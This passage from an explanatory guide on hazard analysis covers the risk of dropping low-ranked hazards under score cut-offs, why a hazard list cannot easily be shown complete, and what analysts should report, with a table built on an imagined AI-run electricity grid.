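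**Dropping low-ranked hazards** is the riskiest use of weak ratings, because nobody looks at a dropped hazard again. The Singapore centre used a cut-off score of 125, while *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used 100, partly to keep the number of failures manageable. A failure that scored 110 would get a closer look only under the lower cut-off. Postponing low-ranked hazards and giving each a review date is safer.

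A team would need evidence that another competent team could add almost nothing to its hazard list before claiming that the list is complete. Comparisons of teams suggest that a second team could add more than that, even for familiar systems.

### What to report with the list

Readers can judge a list only if they know how the analysts made it. The details below fit on a page, and most are easy to record during the work. The example is an imagined report on the AI-run electricity grid.

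| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description used | Version, date, scope, and which statements are guesses | National controller, version 3; 14 of its 40 statements are guesses |
| Analysts | Number, backgrounds, method, time spent, and any use of AI models | Five people using STPA alone for two days each; one AI model, which they saw afterwards |
| Merging rule | When two items count as one, and who decided | Same dangerous state, whatever the cause; two people matched the items separately |
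| Overlap | Agreement for each pair, and items found by only one analyst | Pairs shared 15% to 30%; 60 of the 100 hazards came from one analyst each |
| Discarded items | Every rejected item, with a reason | 22 rejected, 9 of them because the description rules them out |
| Ratings | Each person's ratings before discussion, and the final ones | Severity only; raters differed by two or more points on 18 hazards |
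| Checks done | What each check could have revealed, and what it did reveal | Analysts found 7 of 10 planted hazards; no comparison with real events |

Teams often don't keep each rater's separate scores. In the surface-guided radiotherapy study, two physicists scored the failures independently and then settled their differences with the team, but nobody formally recorded those differences. The final scores may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the physicists nearly agreed from the start or one of them gave way on half the list. Saving both original score sheets would have shown this with almost no extra effort.
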